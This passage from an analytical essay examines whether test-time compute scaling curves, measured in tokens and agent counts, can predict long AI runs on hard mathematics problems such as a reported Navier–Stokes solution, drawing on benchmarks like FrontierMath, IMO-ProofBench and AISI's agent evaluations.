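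The arrangement of the threads affects both a run's position on the curve and its accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a 30-billion-parameter model, describes a method for olympiad proofs that sets no budget in minutes or tokens. The model writes 128 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then selects the best 32, uses the criticisms to write four revisions of each, and repeats the process for up to eight rounds. Eight full rounds would take about 66,600 calls to the model, but only 16 stages, eight of writing and eight of checking, have to run one after another. For easier problems, the paper reduces this to 32 proofs, 16 checks each and two rounds, or about 1,100 calls in four stages. The large budget is therefore about 61 times the small one by total calls, but four times by sequential stages.

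Better coordination can also make a run look too small for its accuracy. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms that humans probably wouldn't have designed* describes a program, written by an AI coding agent, that decides when to start new attempts and when to abandon them. On contest mathematics, it matched the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers with about 70% fewer tokens. Its token count is therefore about half an order of magnitude to the left of the point where the majority-voting curve reaches the same accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among several attempts helped most on questions that models answer without tools and least on tasks with a persistent working environment, including FrontierMath. OpenAI's agents had tools and could exchange messages with thousands of other agents, and no published curve covers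 that arrangement.

The gain from a longer run may depend most on the kind of problem. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on FrontierMath rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, it rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, or about 6 points per tenfold increase. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, the score rose by only 0.3 points while the token budget grew more than 600-fold. If these trends continued over the 2.2 tenfold steps of the clock-time reading, scores would rise by 26 points on FrontierMath, 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam and almost nothing on HealthBench.

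A model's accuracy can differ widely even between sets of olympiad problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the IMO-ProofBench set of 60 proof problems, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 52.4% on advanced problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but 31.7% on newly written ones. A curve based on the first group would have overestimated the model's score on the second by more than 20 points, even without being extended to longer runs.

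A run may also be long because the task was large. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on a task of fixed size. It predicts that a model's costs will at first rise in proportion to the length of the task, as they do for people, and then rise faster as the task approaches the limit of the model's ability. Its chart uses invented data, but AISI has measured something similar. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a human expert a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. These figures come from 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, so they may not apply to mathematics.

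If mathematics follows a similar pattern, a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes may require roughly 130 billion tokens. The run would then belong near the start of a curve for very hard problems rather than far along a curve for contest problems. A shorter run on Navier–Stokes would not have had a 40% chance of success just because the same model solved 40% of some benchmark in half an hour.

The vertical axis needs to match as well. McFadyen and colleagues count an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers is correct, even when the model had no indication of which one. When they scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. In another version of the experiment, the model was told after each submission whether it was right. Resubmitting added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback, compared with 9.3 without it. No one could have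 checked the proofs from OpenAI's agents against a known answer, although Lean can provide similar feedback.

### Whether the curve continues

Even a run that meets all these conditions may lie beyond the point where extra thinking helps. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, relates this point to the model's training. A model trained to solve problems with reasoning chains of up to 100,000 tokens may do no better with a million. Or it may keep improving well beyond the lengths used in training, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

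A few unusually large training tasks should not count as practice at that size, since the model would learn little from them. Tillman therefore defines the limit, N, so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that individually use no more than N. He describes what happens beyond it with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If it stops at 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. The slope, p, compares the measured performance at a larger amount of compute C with a forecast from the curve f fitted below N:

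performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

In the example above, let N be 100,000 tokens. The straight line gives 60% at 10 million tokens. If the model reaches only 50%, it has made half the expected improvement, so p is 0.5. If p is 0.5 throughout, the forecast for the Navier–Stokes run falls to 51% by clock time and 71% by total tokens. Without extrapolation, it is 40% under every reading.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 could not extrapolate in this way. In his view, developers began to master it only in the year before his essay, and perhaps not in every field. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can more easily recognise partial progress. He believes that in many cases there may be no ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N.

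These claims are hard to test because, as Tillman acknowledges, outsiders do not know N for the leading models. If accuracy rises up to 10 million tokens, the model may be extrapolating, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that size. p also depends on the curve chosen for the forecast. If a model reaches 80% at 1.3 million times N, p is 0.65 when measured against the straight line in the example, but 0.81 against the S-shaped curve.

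A plateau is also ambiguous, because an apparent limit can come from a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or poor handling of long texts, as McFadyen and colleagues note. Their set-up replaced earlier work with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, and allowed at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Their 10-million-token attempts were therefore long sequences of fairly short pieces. A model may learn to continue from summaries without learning to use a single chain of a million tokens, so its ceiling could depend on which skill a test requires.

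Their FrontierMath results partly fit Tillman's account. The two oldest models tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. To decide whether a curve was still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling:

g = [accuracy at cap − accuracy at half the cap] ÷ log₁₀ 2

They treated a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase as a plateau. But the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, with five attempts at each under each type of feedback. A single extra success between 5 million and 10 million tokens raises accuracy by 1.7 points, which makes g, the gain per tenfold increase, about 5.5 points. One late solution is therefore enough to count a model as still improving. The newer models may also have had larger training tasks, which would move the plateau without any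 extrapolation.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. At $20 to $30 per million output tokens, that is at most 7 to 10 million tokens per problem. Noam Brown said that OpenAI had also tried other major problems, including Millennium problems, without success, but had not spent much on each and could use much more compute.

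A month later, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with at least 13,000 times as many tokens as it had needed for the average August problem. The extra tokens may explain this success, as Brown's remark would suggest. But OpenAI had also switched to a more capable model and started the agents from a solution to the Euler equations. To separate these causes, it would have to run the new model on the same problem with the August token budget, or run the August model with 130 billion tokens.

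### Measurements from minutes to hours

A curve that already extends from minutes to hours reduces the need for extrapolation. Google DeepMind's charts may provide such a curve for mathematics. Human experts graded all the results. Both versions of Deep Think improved steadily on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench as compute increased. On FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, the January 2026 version rose from 0% to 30% early on, then fluctuated and ended at about 38%. A forecast from the first part of that curve would have been much too optimistic.

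Without units, though, readers cannot tell whether the charts span minutes, hours or both. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the Deep Think version that won gold at the 2025 olympiad scored 65.7% on the advanced problems. If that version ran for as long as it did at the contest, its score would mark a point somewhere within 4.5 hours. The times along the rest of the curve would still be unknown, because a logarithmic axis needs two known points to fix its scale.

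Luong and Mirrokni also plot single points for Aletheia, an agent that uses Deep Think to write solutions, check them for flaws and revise them. It scored just over 90% on the olympiad problems and about 46% on the PhD-level exercises, with less compute than Deep Think needed for its best scores. An outsider who used Deep Think's curve to predict Aletheia's scores would have guessed too low.

The curves from McFadyen and colleagues have a stated unit and probably cover minutes to hours. At the rate implied by TerminalBench's time limit, the last stretch of the FrontierMath curve, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, would run from about 27 minutes to four and a half hours. The times could be longer for mathematics, where a model may write more for each token it reads. The average gain of 11.7 points over this stretch is good evidence that longer runs can help, but a poor basis for a forecast,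 because it came with a spread of 11.0 points and amounts to between one and two more problems solved in a set of 12.

AISI's cybersecurity tests extend further, to 50 million tokens on one set of tasks and 100 million on a simulated attack, The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that agents solved about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which takes a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. A curve of full completions of The Last Ones that stopped at 10 million tokens would have been flat at zero, and extending it in a straight line would have given zero completions at any budget.

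For single problems, the repeated solutions in FrontierMath Erdős give a rough curve in hours. Three of Astra's six solutions to problem 74 arrived within eight hours. No such data exist for runs with thousands of agents. The average agent in the Navier–Stokes run wrote 13 million tokens, which is more than the FrontierMath curve's limit for reading and writing combined, and the whole run wrote 13,000 times that limit.

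A developer could measure the missing part by running the same system with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on hard problems that people have solved but that are not in its training data. At Astra's list price, 13 million output tokens cost $650 per agent. A test on 12 problems would cost about $78,000 with 10 agents and $7.8 million with 1,000, which is more than the Navier–Stokes run's estimated cost at list price.
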